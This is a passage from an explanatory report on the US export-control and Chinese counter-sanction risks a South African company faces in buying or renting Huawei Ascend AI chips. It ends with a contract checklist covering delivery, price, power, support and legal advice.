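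A search in early December 2026 found no revision or withdrawal of the guidance, though one may exist. The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and restricts chips based on US technology in foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. The summary lists no change to the limits in 3A090 and contains nothing about Huawei's customers. The rule could still affect a South African data centre that has Nvidia chips and Chinese tenants.

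The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. Local companies in Malaysia and Brazil may now find Nvidia's chips harder to get. That could help Huawei, which has been looking for customers in both countries. South Africa isn't among the five, so a buyer there has less reason to accept the legal risk of Ascend.

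### Whom the guidance can reach

BIS addresses its guidance to people and companies "in the United States and abroad". Its authority is based on the chip, so a South African company with no American owners or offices could in theory be liable. In *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, Crowell & Moring interprets the guidance as a ban that also applies to non-US companies, and adds that none of the usual licence exceptions applies. The penalties include fines, prison and the loss of export privileges, which would cut a company off from American chips, software and equipment.

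The United States is unlikely to prosecute a small company in Johannesburg over one server. The greater danger is that a bank with American business may decline to fund the purchase, or a freight company may decline to ship the server, because the prohibition also covers financing and transport. A South African bank or mining company with a US share listing has far more to lose than a local firm that buys little from the United States.

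American suppliers may also withdraw their support. According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have told industry groups that they see a problem in most activities connected with these chips, such as selling a part that somebody else will build into an Ascend server or updating software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this reading unclear, because the supplier of a part arguably isn't using or servicing the chip. But a cautious supplier may stop deliveries before a court decides.

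How the guidance applies to the three options is partly open to interpretation. A company that buys an Atlas server orders, stores and uses the chips, and the prohibition mentions all three. A company that rents the chips is probably using them too. Someone who sends a question to Shantou is further removed from the chips, and BIS doesn't discuss that case in the guidance. Under the officials' broad reading, the prohibition could still cover it.

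A trial isn't clearly safe either. BIS promises not to act against anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis, which means finding out what an individual chip can do. Running company software on a borrowed server for two weeks goes beyond that. Lichtenbaum also notes a rule against negotiations that facilitate a prohibited deal, so a buyer has reason to get legal advice before the trial and the price talks.

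BIS recommends that buyers ask their supplier to confirm both licences, one for the design files and one for the finished chips. Lichtenbaum writes that licences for advanced chips are generally unavailable for China, so Huawei probably has neither.

### China's response

Broadband Breakfast reported that the guidance came only days after the United States and China had agreed in Geneva to ease their trade dispute. China's commerce ministry called the guidance an abuse of export controls. On 21 May 2025, the ministry warned that any organisation or person that carries out or helps carry out the US measures may be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

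A company with business in both the US and China therefore risks American penalties if it uses Ascend chips, and may risk Chinese ones if it cancels an order and cites the US guidance as the reason. It can avoid the Chinese penalties by deciding against Ascend before it signs anything. It will usually also have commercial reasons for that decision, such as price, delivery time or the work of adapting its software.

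### What to get in writing

Huawei has published none of the commercial terms for South Africa. Before signing, a buyer needs at least these:

1. **Delivery date.** The contract should give a date for working equipment on site and allow the buyer to cancel if Huawei misses it. It should also name the exact version of the chip, including its memory and number of cores.
2. **Price.** At Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 per chip, the 64 chips in one cabinet would cost about $1.3 million before anything else. The quotation should include installation, software licences, spare parts and the price of later expansion, and should state who bears changes in the exchange rate.
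3. **Power needs.** The buyer needs the maximum draw as well as the typical one. A cabinet that draws 100 kilowatts all year uses 876 megawatt-hours, which costs about $88,000 at 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting the building's cooling. After years of rolling power cuts in South Africa, the buyer should also plan for backup power. Eight hours without the grid would take 800 kilowatt-hours for the cabinet alone.
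4. **Support.** Huawei should state how many trained engineers it has in the country, which spare parts it keeps there, how quickly it will replace a failed board and for how many years it will update the software. The contract should also settle who pays if new American or Chinese rules stop the supply of parts.
5. **Legal advice on US rules.** This should come from a lawyer who knows US export controls and doesn't work for Huawei. The buyer also needs written answers from its bank, its insurer and its main American suppliers on whether they would continue to serve a company that uses Ascend chips.
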